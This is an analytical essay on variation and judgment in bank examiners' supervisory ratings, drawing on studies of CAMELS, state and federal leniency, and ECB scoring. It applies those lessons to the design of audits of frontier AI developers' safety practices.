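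When a bank's rating was one grade worse only because of the examiner assigned, its main capital ratio rose by 1.79 percentage points within a year, or 24 percent of the median. Its loan growth also fell by 9.68 percentage points. The effects two and three years later were about the same size but less precisely estimated. The next examiner rated the bank 0.60 of a grade better, presumably because it had become more cautious. The bank's existing loans performed no differently, as one would expect if it had been no riskier than other banks to begin with.

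These are the effects of a whole grade, and most examiners differ by much less. For a difference of 0.135 of a grade, the estimates imply about a quarter of a point more capital and 1.3 points less loan growth. The full effect falls on the few banks that a tough examiner pushes into a worse grade. The estimates also include the effects of everything else a tough examiner does, such as pressing managers to change their plans, so the grade alone may matter somewhat less.

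Uncertainty about ratings seems to affect banks even before an examiner arrives. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far examiners' ratings in each state had differed from predicted ratings over the previous five years, at banks other than the one in question. Banks can't see each other's ratings, but they can see their neighbors suddenly raising capital or cutting loans. Being in a state and period with fairly unpredictable ratings (the 75th percentile) rather than fairly predictable ones (the 25th) was associated with 0.74 points less loan growth and 0.37 points more capital. This evidence is weaker than the rest because banks aren't randomly assigned to states, though the regression controls for each bank's last rating, its finances and any permanent features of its state.

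Some economists are relaxed about this caution. Repullo argues that noise encourages prudence, and Claudia Buch, who chairs the European Central Bank's supervisory board, allows that more conservative banks might be desirable (Buch (2025), *Comments on the paper by Sumit Agarwal, Bernardo Morais, Amit Seru*). They may be right about banks, which can always hold a little more capital. But noise is an odd way to encourage prudence, since a supervisor who wants more capital can ask for it, and the borrowers who lose their loans get nothing in return.

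### The same pattern in large loans

Bank examinations put one person in charge, but the separate Shared National Credit Program uses a panel. Under this program, the three federal agencies review large corporate loans that several supervised institutions hold jointly. Two examiners from different agencies rate each loan independently, and a third breaks the tie if they disagree.

Ivanov and Wang (2019), in *The Impact of Bank Supervision on Corporate Credit*, studied 18,608 of these reviews from 2007 to 2016, when the program covered loans of more than $20 million. For each loan, they calculated how often the first examiner had passed other loans that year, relative to the average in the same district. When the first examiner was one standard deviation more lenient, the loan's chance of an adverse final rating fell by about 11 percentage points. That is more than a quarter of the overall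 rate of adverse ratings, which was 36 percent for credit lines and 42 percent for term loans.

That is a large effect for a system that includes a second opinion. The panel may be less independent than it looks, because the first examiner assembles the file that the others use. The loans were also hard to rate, since the agencies pick the larger and riskier ones for review.

Assignment is less random here than in bank examinations. Supervisors match examiners to loans by agency, location and industry, and sometimes call in specialists. Ivanov and Wang control for these factors, and their estimate barely changes when they add details that emerged only during the review, such as collateral and loan conditions. That makes it unlikely, though not impossible, that strict examiners were getting the worse loans.

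Within a year of an adverse rating, banks cut the affected credit lines by about 12 percent compared with similar loans. Small borrowers suffered most because they had no access to lenders outside the banking system. The ratings are confidential, so these companies never learned that an examiner's strictness had reduced their credit. Banks appealed fewer than one rating in 400 and won about a fifth of those appeals.

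### Six developers, five years

The bank numbers give a rough idea of what to expect from AI audits. Suppose six frontier developers, the number that signed the White House accord, each have an audit every year for five years. Suppose also that all six deserve to pass every time, and that an auditor wrongly gives an adverse verdict at the bank rate of 4.2 percent. Over the 30 audits, the chance of at least one unwarranted adverse verdict is

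1 − (1 − 0.042)³⁰ ≈ 0.72

or about 72 percent. A particular developer would have about a 19 percent chance of at least one over the five years. With the lower error rate of 2.4 percent, the chance for the whole group falls to about 52 percent.

The calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is doubtful because a developer that keeps the same auditor is subject to the same habits each year. In the extreme case, where the first year's verdict repeats every year, six developers amount to only six draws, and the chance that at least one is wrongly failed falls to about 23 percent. But that developer would fail five times in a row, which would look like solid confirmation of the verdict.

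The 4.2 percent also comes from a different job, that of public employees who use a shared manual and whose superiors review their ratings. Nobody knows the rate for AI auditors. Developers choose their auditors, which should make unwarranted adverse verdicts rarer and unwarranted passes more common. The illustration is best read as a warning about small numbers. With six companies and one public verdict each per year, a single error could shape what legislators and customers think of a company, and there would be too few verdicts to show that it was an error.

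### What to expect from AI audits

If two qualified auditors separately examine the same frontier developer against the same safety framework, they will probably agree on most of the facts but reach different verdicts in a substantial share of cases. They are likely to disagree most on judgments that resemble the management rating. In Illinois, these include whether a deviation is "material", whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority, and whether a list of shortcomings amounts to a failure of substantial compliance. Each audit firm is also likely to have a lasting tendency to be strict or lenient.

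AI auditors are likely to disagree more than bank examiners, who have decades of practice with a common scale. European bank supervisors reduce disagreement further. In the system Buch describes, a formula generates an initial score, supervisors may adjust it only within a set range, and a separate department compares the results with those of similar banks. Neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord sets up such a system. A large audit firm could set similar rules for its own staff, but those rules would make its auditors agree only with each other, not with a rival firm's auditors.

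The best test would be paired audits, in which two firms audit the same developer without conferring. The prediction would be wrong if the firms gave the same verdict at least 95 percent of the time and listed mostly the same material deviations. A weaker test is whether the number of deviations changes more when a developer switches firms than when it keeps the same one, as it should unless the firms apply one standard. Clean opinions for every developer would not count either way, because auditors who pass everyone will agree even if their standards differ.

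## Does examiner judgment add information or only noise?

Part of examiners' judgment is noise, but the rest may be useful soft information. An agency that forbade examiners to depart from the figures would eliminate both.

Two teams of economists with access to confidential ratings lean toward opposite answers, though they differ more in emphasis than in evidence. Agarwal and colleagues present examiner judgment largely as a source of noise that agencies should limit, though not eliminate. Beyhaghi and colleagues, who all work in the Federal Reserve System, present it as the way supervisors produce information that markets lack.

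### Examiners against a formula

Since the 1950s, some psychologists have argued that simple formulas, even ones that weight every factor equally, forecast better than experienced professionals. Agarwal and colleagues tested whether this holds for bank examiners.

The test requires an outcome that the rating itself did not change, and the study uses two that come close. The first is the change in a bank's late and non-performing loans from the quarter before the rating to the quarter after it. The bank made nearly all of those loans before the examination. The second is the bank's next rating, usually about a year later. A harsh rating makes a bank more cautious, which should improve its next rating. If harsh ratings still tend to precede more harsh ratings, the examiner probably noticed a real problem.

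When an examiner rated a bank worse than its figures predicted, the bank's loans tended to deteriorate in the following quarter, and its next rating tended to be worse too. On average, then, examiners' deviations from the predicted rating contain information.

Agarwal and colleagues then compared the actual composite rating with the one their regression predicted from the bank's figures. They measured how reliably each ranked banks that went on to deteriorate as riskier than banks that did not. The examiners' ratings did better, although neither forecast loan performance well over so short a period.

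The formula was a weak benchmark because Agarwal and colleagues had fitted it to imitate examiners, not to predict loan losses. They chose not to test a modern machine-learning model because they expected progress to soon make the result out of date. They showed that examiners know something beyond a standard reading of the bank's accounts. It is still unknown whether examiners know more than a good model could extract from the same accounts.

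Agarwal and colleagues sorted examiners into three groups by how far they usually strayed from the predicted rating. The deviations of the group that strayed furthest were no better at forecasting than those of the others, although the examiners who use judgment most might be expected to forecast best if judgment is informative. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the examiners who strayed furthest add noise without adding predictive power.

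That conclusion is somewhat too strong, because the comparison measures how much predictive power each grade of deviation has. If the extra deviation were pure noise, that predictive power should be lower. If it is about the same, examiners who deviate more are adding both information and noise. The result does rule out that these examiners are unusually perceptive.

### Fixed weights for the same grades

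Agarwal and colleagues also tried a compromise that kept the six component grades examiners had given but combined them with fixed weights: 29 percent for management instead of the usual 49, 20 percent for asset quality, and between 11 and 15 percent for each of the other four. This removes examiners' freedom to decide how much each component matters but keeps their judgment of each one.

The fixed-weight composite forecast loan performance slightly better than the examiners' own composite, but it was worse at forecasting the next rating. This is odd because Agarwal and colleagues had picked the weights that best predicted the next rating. They suggest that the next examiner has seen the old composite and leans toward it, which would give the examiners' version an unfair advantage. The examiners' composite may also reflect something real that the component grades miss.

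The evidence for fixed weights is therefore weaker than the study's abstract implies, because it consists of a small gain on one kind of outcome, measured over a period too short for most bad management to cause damage. It seems safe to conclude only that fixed weights would remove one source of disagreement between examiners with little or no loss of near-term accuracy.

### What examiners learn by being there

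Beyhaghi and colleagues studied when examiners depart from the figures, using 25,245 examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies between 2005 and 2023. Only the Federal Reserve rates these companies, on a scale from 1 to 5 much like CAMELS, so differences between agencies can't distort the results.

Their main benchmark predicts each rating from the company's previous rating and five simple figures, including its size, capital and profit, and explains 72.5 percent of the variation in ratings. For publicly traded companies, adding 28 more measures, some of them from the stock market, raised the share explained only from 67.6 to 71.0 percent. Beyhaghi and colleagues take this as a sign that supervision is mostly systematic and based on observable facts. But the previous rating is also an examiner's judgment. If one examiner misjudges a company and the next few repeat the grade, the mistake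 counts as systematic in the benchmark.

After rounding, the average rating was 0.219 of a grade from the benchmark, so roughly one examination in five ended a full grade off. Beyhaghi and colleagues reasoned that if these deviations come from private information, they should be larger where examiners can learn more. The table shows how the average deviation varied with circumstances.

| Circumstance | Change in average deviation |
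|---|---|
| Examiner's office at least 50 miles away, compared with under 25 | −0.033 |
| Examination off-site, compared with on-site | −0.027 |
| Both distant and off-site, compared with close and on-site | about −0.07 |
| Company publicly traded, compared with privately held | −0.042 |

These effects are modest. When examinations move off-site, about 27 fewer in every thousand end a grade away from the benchmark. Working off-site mattered mainly for privately held companies, about which outsiders know little.

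Agencies might send examiners on-site because they already suspect trouble, which would produce the same pattern. To check, Beyhaghi and colleagues looked at companies whose examiner had changed. Examiners based further away still deviated less from the benchmark, by 0.019 of a grade, or 0.035 after accounting for the habits of each examiner's office. The effect of on-site visits faded in this test, perhaps because few companies switched between on-site and off-site examinations.

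A larger deviation isn't necessarily a better rating. An examiner who spends a week at a bank learns facts but also forms impressions, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that people tend to trust their impressions of faces and conversations too much. Beyhaghi and colleagues answer that an examiner's personal taste would not vary with the distance from the office. That is a good reply to the idea that deviations are just habitual toughness, but it doesn't rule out bias from in-person impressions, since a charming chief executive is also more persuasive in person.

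Beyhaghi and colleagues also found that in the year after a rating one grade tougher than predicted, companies' assets were 5.9 percent lower and their capital ratios 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. They interpret this as a response to information, because it held when they compared ratings by the same examiner. But *Noisy Experts?* found that banks also cut back when they get a tough examiner by chance, so the response can't show whether the rating was right.

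Unexpectedly lenient ratings are more revealing because non-performing loans rose after them, by about 0.1 percent of assets against an average of 1.3 percent. If examiners had been lenient because they had learned something reassuring, the companies should have had fewer bad loans afterwards. The leniency was either mistaken or let the companies relax, and a supervisor would not want to protect that kind of judgment in either case.

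### When examiners go away, and when they turn up at random

Studies of what happens to banks when examiners gain or lose access are more persuasive. Beyhaghi and colleagues summarize two from 2021. Gopalan, Kalda and Manela found that when supervisors closed offices, leaving examiners further from the banks, oversight weakened and banks took more risk. Kandrac and Schlusche found that on-site examinations let supervisors collect deeper information and materially changed ratings.

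*The Value of On-Site Supervision* (Starling Insights, 2026) describes a European Central Bank study that compared on-site inspections with desk-based reviews. The researchers tracked how much money banks set aside for losses on commercial property loans after the Covid pandemic. The amount rose after an on-site inspection and stayed higher, while the effect of a desk-based review lasted up to a year. The researchers controlled for differences in the banks' risk, but supervisors had still chosen which banks to inspect.

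Random selection avoids that problem, and the Shared National Credit Program for large corporate loans used it. In *Internal Loan Ratings, Supervision, and Procyclical Leverage*, Gaul, Jones and colleagues (2025) studied the program for the years 2007 to 2015. Each year examiners had to review loans that met set criteria, and the program sampled randomly from the rest, at rates that depended on features such as the loan's size and previous rating. Banks submitted their own rating of every loan before they knew which ones examiners would read.

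Banks' own initial ratings tended to be too generous. In data from 1994 to 2021, the average loan's rating fell by about 0.07 of a grade a year on a five-grade scale. Some decline is natural, since a loan that starts in the top grade can only stay there or fall. But ratings fell more for loans on which the bank had initially charged a higher interest rate. The banks evidently knew these loans were riskier but didn't reflect that in the ratings.

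Gaul and colleagues estimate that examinations made ratings 41.8 percent more timely, mostly because examiners brought forward downgrades. That figure partly reflects examiners being stricter than banks, because the final rating of an examined loan is the examiners' own. The effect on loans that no examiner had reviewed is better evidence. After examiners reviewed more of a bank's loans in one industry, the bank downgraded more of its unexamined loans in that industry. The share of loans that examiners had downgraded did not have this effect, which suggests that banks were learning from the reviews and not just anticipating more downgrades.

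In the same program, Ivanov and Wang found that a loan's rating depends heavily on who examines it first. Both findings can be true, because a bank learns something about its loans from a review even though the exact grade depends on the reviewer.

### Mistakes that examiners make together

Examiners can agree with each other and still be wrong, and Beyhaghi and colleagues found that ratings as a whole drift over time. Ratings were most lenient during the 2007–2009 financial crisis, when the average was 0.280 of a grade more lenient than the benchmark. In 2014, after Congress had tightened bank regulation, the average was 0.080 of a grade tougher than the benchmark. Ratings were lenient again in the years before several US banks collapsed in 2023. The swing between the crisis and 2014 was 0.36 of a grade, more than twice the 0.135 spread between individual examiners in *Noisy Experts?*, although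 the two studies used different rating systems and benchmarks.

Some of the leniency in the crisis may be an artefact of the benchmark. It applies one formula to the whole period, so its predicted ratings fall as soon as a bank's figures do, while examiners may take longer to adjust theirs. Even so, a regulator that measured only disagreement between examiners would have missed most of the leniency.

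In the ECB's system, a formula produces a starting score and supervisors adjust it. On the four-grade scale, they could improve the score by one notch or worsen it by two. Because the starting score is recorded, researchers can see the effect of judgment directly, whereas American researchers have to estimate what an examiner's rating would have been without it.

*The role of judgement in supervisory scores and additional capital requirements* (Bobeică and Oprică) compares starting and final scores for about 100 large banks from 2016 to 2024. Even with limits on its use, judgment accounted for 41 percent of the average change when a bank's score improved and 47 percent when it worsened.

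The formula averages four scores, for business model, governance, capital and liquidity, so each has a weight of 25 percent. Bobeică and Oprică estimated how much supervisors' adjustments changed those weights.

| Element | Weight in the formula | Approximate weight after judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Business model | 25% | 10% |
| Governance | 25% | 17% |
| Capital | 25% | 16% |
| Liquidity | 25% | 7% |
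| Credit risk, counted separately | 0% | 11% |

The adjusted weights add up to much less than 100 percent because supervisors generally smoothed the scores, so a change in one element moved the total less than it would have under the formula. They also put extra emphasis on credit risk, especially when lowering a bank's score after the pandemic. In an average, strong results elsewhere can hide a bad loan book, and supervisors apparently corrected for that.

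Between 20 and 30 percent of the variation in these adjustments followed patterns common to supervisors across the euro area. Most of the rest was specific to the bank or the supervisor. Bobeică and Oprică reasonably interpret the common part as shared priorities. For instance, they link the low weight on liquidity to the ample cash in the banking system at the time. But supervisors with the same priorities can also overlook the same risks, and comparing them with one another would not reveal this. The estimates also don't show whether the adjusted scores forecast trouble better than the formula's.

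### Silicon Valley Bank's management rating

People who defend examiner judgment often point to Silicon Valley Bank, where a management rating of 3 was enough by itself to lower the overall rating to 3. Supervisors had lowered the management rating the year before the bank failed, according to Starling Insights' *How US Bank Examination is Changing* (2026). Agarwal and colleagues, who mostly argue for limits on judgment, accept that it helped in this case.

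As a rough calculation, if management is rated 3 and every other component is rated 2, the weighted average is 2 plus the weight on management.

| Weight on management | Weighted average | Rounded composite |
|---|---|---|
| 29%, the fixed weight that Agarwal and colleagues tested | 2.29 | 2 |
| 49%, the average weight from 1998 to 2020 | 2.49 | 2 |
| 56%, the average weight after the 2008 crisis | 2.56 | 3 |

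Under the fixed weights, Silicon Valley Bank would have kept a satisfactory rating until it collapsed.

The case is still mixed evidence for both sides. Examiners were right to worry about management, but they also rated the bank's liquidity 2 shortly before a run on its deposits destroyed it. Their composite rating of 3 means, by definition, that failure is unlikely. At Signature Bank, which collapsed the same month, examiner judgment failed altogether. Examiners rated its management satisfactory for years, although the FDIC's own review later identified poor management as the central cause of its failure.

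Two banks are too few to show whether examiner judgment adds information. The public record is also skewed, because supervisors release a bank's ratings only after it has collapsed, according to Starling Insights' summary of a report by the journalist Kyle Campbell. Nobody outside the agencies can count the banks that improved after a bad management rating, or the sound banks that received one undeservedly.

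### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In October 2025 two American bank regulators, the OCC and the FDIC, proposed limiting examiners' formal criticisms mainly to practices that could do material financial harm. They have focused their examinations on such practices since August 2026.

In May 2026, the FFIEC proposed the first revision of CAMELS in three decades. The proposal would end the special consideration that examiners give to management when they set the composite rating (Orrick, *FFIEC proposes revisions to interagency bank rating system*, 2026). Examiners would also generally need to show a link to the bank's financial condition before downgrading its management rating. ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators release proposed changes to CAMELS rating system* (2026) describes the aim as giving material financial risks more emphasis than shortcomings in policies, procedures and documentation.

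Michelle Bowman, who chairs the FFIEC and heads supervision at the Federal Reserve, told Congress that ratings should not reflect "isolated or process-driven deficiencies". Banks have long complained that examiners use the management rating for concerns that have little to do with financial risk. David Zaring, a legal scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, described a view of such supervision as checking whether a bank has attended to every small detail. Some in the industry wanted regulators to go further and consider dropping the management rating (Law360's *Banking Industry Pushes For Lighter Load On 'Camels'*).

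One critic, Clifford Rossi, a former Citigroup risk officer who now teaches at the University of Maryland, argues in *Proposed CAMELS changes would ignore time-tested warning signs* (2026) that less scrutiny of management would cause regulators to miss clear signs of future problems. The Wells Fargo scandal, in which staff opened accounts without customers' permission, supports his argument because it came to light when the bank's finances looked healthy. Another critic, Phillip Basil of the advocacy group Better Markets, expects a rigid standard of financial risk to force regulators to specify how much risk is acceptable, so that the government ends up telling banks how to manage it.

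Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisors all complained that the proposal left "material financial risk" too ambiguous. Bowman said the "clear, specific factors" in the final version, which the agencies have yet to adopt, would help supervisors and banks focus on material risks. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly (Newsroom America).

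If the agencies adopt changes to the management rating like those proposed in May, examiners will still have to choose how to weight the components of the composite rating. Some will keep counting management as half of the composite while others cut its weight sharply, so disagreement about the composite may fall less than supporters hope.

The requirement for a financial link is more worrying. A management rating is most useful when it differs from what the accounts show. If examiners must wait until problems appear in the accounts, the rating will mostly repeat the other five components, and warnings about banks that are badly run but still profitable will become rarer. The loss of information should be greatest at privately held banks, where examiners seem to learn most from being on site.

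Examiners will also shift from arguing about whether management deserves a 2 or a 3 to arguing about whether a weakness could materially affect the bank's finances. An agency could reduce this disagreement by giving examiners worked examples and checking their answers against each other. Similarly, Scott (2026), in *In the CAMELS system, the problem is measurement, not management*, wants regulators to work with the industry on evidence protocols and illustrative metrics for management, so that examiners can assess it consistently without ignoring it. His approach fits the evidence better than either keeping the old system or shrinking the management rating, although nobody has tested it on bank ratings.

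A delay at the OCC would at least let economists compare ratings of similar banks under the old and new rules, if other agencies adopt the new system first. Morgan Lewis reports that some have suggested publishing composite ratings after 90 or 180 days. That would let outsiders make the same comparison, but it might also start a run on a weak bank that could have recovered.

### Checklists and open judgment in AI audits

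AI auditors can work from a checklist, checking whether the developer's safety framework contains each required part and whether the developer ran the tests it promised. They can also judge open questions, such as whether those tests could have detected a dangerous ability, or whether the head of safety could really stop a release. The Illinois law requires some of both but doesn't specify how auditors should combine their findings into an opinion on substantial compliance.

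Checklist audits will probably be more consistent, since two firms that check the same documents against the same list should usually reach the same answer. But a careful reader of the developer's published framework could have guessed most of what their reports contain, just as examiners who work remotely stay closer to what the figures predict. Auditors who interview staff and test models themselves will disagree more often but will find more of the serious problems.

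The auditors who depart furthest from standard practice will probably not be the most perceptive. If so, a firm's reputation for unusually harsh or mild reports would be poor evidence of how perceptive it is.

The most reliable arrangement is likely to be one in which auditors use open judgment to grade each topic and a fixed rule turns the grades into a verdict. Auditors could overrule the verdict only within set limits and with written reasons, as ECB supervisors do. The limits matter because people tend to overrule formulas too readily. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2018 study of hiring in which managers overrode a formula's recommendations even when they had no extra information. Confidence in this design should be moderate, since fixed weights improved bank ratings only slightly and on only one of the two outcomes tested.

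No design of this kind would stop all auditors from drifting in the same direction. If they behave like bank examiners, their standards will loosen in quiet years and tighten after a disaster. Paired audits would not detect this, because both auditors' standards would shift together. One way to detect it would be to keep some old cases and have new auditors judge them again every few years.

Researchers could test the advantage of open judgment by having one auditor examine a developer with only a checklist and the developer's documents, while giving another auditor access to its staff and models. They could then compare both reports with the safety incidents that the developer later had to disclose under state law. The prediction would fail if the checklist auditor identified the weaknesses behind those incidents about as often as the other auditor did. A clear answer would take years because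 there are only a handful of developers and there may be few serious incidents.

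## Why do state and federal agencies rate the same bank differently?

State agencies give the same banks better ratings than federal agencies do, probably because state officials worry more about what a harsh rating would do to the local economy. Weak training and inexperience at some state agencies seem to widen the gap. Most of the evidence comes from *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal and colleagues, 2014). *Noisy Experts?*, a later paper with two of the same authors, compared individual examiners instead of agencies.

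### Each bank as its own comparison

When state and federal agencies alternate examinations on a set schedule, researchers can compare the ratings they give the same bank. Comparing banks under state supervision with different banks under purely federal supervision would prove little, because banks choose their charters and weak banks may choose differently from strong ones.

Suppose a bank is rated 2, 2 and 2 by federal examiners and 2, 1 and 2 by state examiners in the years between. Its federal average is 0.33 of a grade worse. For one bank this could be luck, because its best year may have been one when the state examined it. Over thousands of banks, good and bad years should fall about equally on both kinds of agency.

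Agarwal and colleagues estimated the average gap with a regression:

Ratingᵢₜ = αᵢ + γₜ + δ·Federalᵢₜ + εᵢₜ

Here α is a constant for each bank i that accounts for anything permanent about the bank, such as its line of business, and γ is a constant for each quarter t. Federal equals 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did, so δ is the average difference between federal and state examinations of the same bank.

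The data cover 45,102 ratings of 6,626 banks from 1996 to 2010. Banks that began the period with a federal examination were similar to those that began with a state one. Among banks outside the Federal Reserve System, the average starting ratings were 1.54 and 1.55. The sample includes only banks whose previous rating was 1 or 2, so the results describe how agencies treat banks that looked healthy at their previous examination.

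### How large the gap is

Federal ratings were on average 0.095 of a grade worse than state ratings, so roughly one federal examination in ten ended a grade worse than a state examination would have. The gap was almost identical for the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, and it fell only to 0.081 when Agarwal and colleagues controlled for each bank's size, profits and capital. The gap is somewhat smaller than the typical difference between individual examiners.

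The changes in ratings show the pattern more plainly.

| Change in rating | Federal examinations | State examinations |
|---|---|---|
| Downgrades | 3,665 (62%) | 2,281 (38%) |
| Downgrades to 3 or worse | 1,886 (69%) | 844 (31%) |
| Upgrades | 1,332 (45%) | 1,619 (55%) |

Agarwal and colleagues say that federal agencies downgrade banks almost twice as often as state agencies. The ratio is about 1.6 for all downgrades and 2.2 for those that push a bank into the problem range. The Federal Reserve had the highest ratio, with 2.7 downgrades for each one by the state agencies it alternated with, compared with 1.5 for the FDIC.

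State agencies then reverse part of the downgrade. On average, a bank's rating worsened by about 0.07 of a grade at its first federal examination and recovered by about 0.05 at the state examination that followed, a pattern that repeated over several cycles.

The gap between state and federal ratings was widest for management, at 0.119 of a grade, and narrowest for liquidity, at 0.057. Capital, which examiners can largely read off the accounts, was in between at 0.074. Agencies therefore differ most where examiners have the most room for judgment, but they also differ on components that depend much less on judgment.

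Banks also reported more bad loans, higher costs, lower profits and slightly more capital after a federal examination than after a state one. The share of non-performing loans rose by 0.04 percentage points, against an average of 1.16 percent. A change of examiner is unlikely to make loans go bad within a few months, so banks were presumably admitting to bad loans that they had previously reported as good.

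Some of these changes began up to two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. Agarwal and colleagues call this window-dressing and argue that the true gap in ratings must be larger than the one they measured, because banks prepare for the stricter federal examiners. They mention these early changes but don't print the estimates. The term "window-dressing" may be unfair, since a bank that books its losses before an examination is making its accounts more accurate.

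Later evidence fits that kinder reading. Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, tracked how often banks corrected Call Reports they had already filed. Corrections became slightly more common in the two months before an examination and jumped in the month it began. They were more common around federal examinations than state ones, even though banks knew well in advance which agency was coming. Among banks that later failed, capital fell by about 9 percent of assets over their last five years, and about 4 of those 9 points appeared only through corrections.

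### Whether the lenient agency is wrong

A gap between two agencies' ratings doesn't show which agency is right. Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap was wider in states where more banks failed. It was about 40 percent wider in a state with a failure rate one standard deviation above average. The gap was also wider in states where banks had repaid less of their aid from the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the federal rescue fund of 2008, and where the FDIC had sold the assets of failed banks at deeper discounts.

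Some of these links weakened when Agarwal and colleagues put all the measures into one regression. The link with failures fell to almost zero, and the link with unrepaid aid lost statistical significance. The links with the discount on asset sales and the share of "problem banks", meaning banks with a composite rating of 4 or 5, held up. But examiners assign those ratings, so the share of problem banks is not a fully independent check on them.

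The same difficulty affects a test on individual banks. A bank was more likely to become a problem bank later if federal examiners had been much tougher than state examiners in the past. A gap one standard deviation wider raised the likelihood by 40 percent, after controlling for the bank's earlier ratings. The state's leniency may have delayed repairs, or strict federal examiners may have gone on to give these banks a 4.

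Better evidence that alternation softened supervision comes from its start in the mid-1990s, when the tougher agency began examining state banks half as often. Agarwal and colleagues compared about 1,000 banks in the two years before and the two years after the change, using similar national banks and savings banks as a control group. Ratings of the alternating banks improved by 0.08 of a grade relative to the control group, and their reported non-performing loans fell by 0.15 percentage points.

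The arrangement is hard to defend as a sensible division of labor, in which a quick check by the state alternates with a thorough one by a federal agency. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a junior doctor doesn't normally overturn a senior doctor's diagnosis, which is roughly what state agencies do when they upgrade a bank's rating. State agencies are also most lenient when banks are in most danger, which a sensible division of labor wouldn't explain.

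### Why state agencies are softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the gap widened with concern for the local economy, with a lack of resources, or with officials' self-interest.

The local economy had the largest effect on the gap between federal and state ratings. The gap was about 50 percent wider when a state's unemployment rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 20 percent wider when house price growth was one standard deviation lower. A bank with a bad rating may close or sell itself to a buyer from another state, and the area can lose jobs and loans either way. State officials have to deal with those losses, while federal agencies care more about the banking system as a whole. State agencies are therefore most lenient with banks in a slump, when delay is most dangerous.

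The regression can't fully separate protectiveness from local knowledge, which may help state examiners tell a sound bank in a bad year from a bad bank. But if better information explained their gentler ratings, those ratings should go with fewer problems later, and nothing in the data suggests they do.

**Resources** mattered less. States that spent a larger share of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, rated banks more like the federal agencies did. The training effect was about 10 percent of the gap and borderline significant. Neither the number of examiners per bank nor the agency's budget per dollar of supervised assets made a detectable difference.

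Agarwal and colleagues found little evidence that **self-interest** explains leniency. None of their measures of how often a state's officials were convicted of corruption, how strict its integrity laws were or how well its institutions worked predicted leniency. States whose examiners more often moved to jobs in private finance were, if anything, stricter, which the team takes as evidence against the revolving-door explanation. But they also use this figure to measure examiners' skill, so it can't settle either question by itself.

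One proxy for corruption that Agarwal and colleagues used, state and local spending per person, did predict leniency. Earlier economists had linked such spending to conditions that favor corruption. Its link to the gap between state and federal ratings was about as strong as that of unemployment, and it stayed strong when the researchers added their other measures. They say it is hard to conclude from this that high-spending states have captured regulators, and they are right, because spending per person is a poor measure of capture. But a state's general record on corruption is also a poor measure of how its bank examiners behave, so "no support" for self-interest here means that crude tests found little evidence of it.

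Agarwal and colleagues had been more open to regulatory capture in their January 2012 draft, writing in the abstract that it could explain some of the differences between states. They based this on their finding that state agencies were especially lenient toward larger banks. States charge banks fees in proportion to their assets, so a state loses more when a large bank leaves, while the FDIC and the Federal Reserve charge nothing for these examinations.

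The revisions kept the finding about size but changed its interpretation. According to the 2013 version, the finding fits all three explanations, because a large bank pays more fees, employs more people and is harder to understand. That is a fairer account of the evidence, and the published version finds no support for self-interest. Readers who cite the study as evidence of regulatory capture are probably citing the draft.

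### The state supervisors' reply

In March 2012 the president of the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, the professional association of state bank regulators, sent the four economists a letter. CSBS (2012) complained that nobody had consulted a state regulator and called the suggestion of capture insulting and without "a single piece of evidence". The revised paper dropped the suggestion.

The state supervisors' main technical objection was that state and federal examiners work together. Each takes part in many of the other's examinations, and they usually talk before a downgrade. It would then be a mistake to credit a rating to whichever agency led the examination. Agarwal and colleagues kept crediting the lead agency but reported that their results didn't change when they left out the larger banks that usually have joint examinations. The objection also weakens the state supervisors'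 own case, because coordination probably makes the measured gap too small. If the agencies settled every rating together, it wouldn't matter which of them led, and the gap would be close to zero.

CSBS also pointed out that, contrary to the draft, ratings can change between examinations, as they often did in the financial crisis, when regulators downgraded banks based on their Call Reports. The 2013 version says in one place that ratings "rarely" change between visits but elsewhere treats them as fixed, so it only partly answers the criticism. The inconsistency probably matters little for the calm years in the sample and more for 2008 to 2010.

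The state supervisors pointed out that, in the draft's figures, the FDIC was more likely than the states to upgrade banks as well as to downgrade them. In that draft, Agarwal and colleagues wrote that state agencies did not systematically overturn federal decisions. In the later version, they report that the states partly do, and they attribute 54 percent of upgrades at these banks to the states. The downgrade result was stable across versions, so it deserves more trust than the upgrade result.

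The most fundamental objection was that a harsher rating isn't necessarily more accurate. CSBS described supervision as partly an art, in which officials who know the local conditions can often rescue a troubled bank without a downgrade or a formal order. The revision only partly answered this objection with its evidence on unrepaid aid, asset sales and later problem banks, and it acknowledged that the ideal number of problem banks isn't zero.

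In 2013 the economists were still using Washington Mutual, the largest bank failure in American history, as their opening example. State supervisors had objected that the bank's main supervisor was a federal agency, the Office of Thrift Supervision, and that no state had been involved. The case shows two agencies obstructing each other, but it provides no evidence of state leniency.

CSBS also asked why anyone would study small banks when the federal agencies had been so lenient with the largest. Minutes of an FDIC board meeting from November 2008 record that Citigroup's liquidity had a rating of 3 while the OCC was close to shutting the company's national banks for lack of cash. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC, asked how that could be. The head of the OCC answered that the rating reflected the rescue the board was about to approve. CSBS had an obvious interest in changing the subject,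 but the example is a useful warning that federal agencies, though stricter than states toward community banks, may not be strict toward a firm whose collapse they fear.

### What strict supervision does to a failing bank

If federal agencies are stricter for reasons unrelated to a bank's health, economists can use examination schedules to measure the effects of strictness. Correia and colleagues did this for the financial crisis. From about 3,600 banks that qualified for alternating state and federal examinations, they picked out those whose last four examinations had alternated and whose latest was led by the state. These banks were due for a federal examination soon after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Others happened to be due for a state examination, and the two groups had looked similar before the crisis.

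A single early federal examination had lasting effects. Examiners were overstretched and concentrated on banks they had already marked as troubled, so a bank downgraded early kept getting attention. The table shows the estimated effect of at least one federal examination in the first 18 months after Lehman's collapse.

| Outcome, late 2008 to 2013 | Effect of stricter supervision | Average bank |
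|---|---|---|
| Composite rating | 0.22 of a grade worse | 2.05 |
| Public enforcement action | 5.7 points more likely | 18% |
| Failure | 3.2 points more likely | 3.4% |
| Time from Lehman's collapse to failure, if the bank failed | 432 days shorter | 962 days |
| Cost to the FDIC, if the bank failed | 9.2% of assets lower | 22% of assets |
| Growth in lending | 5.8 points lower | 14% |

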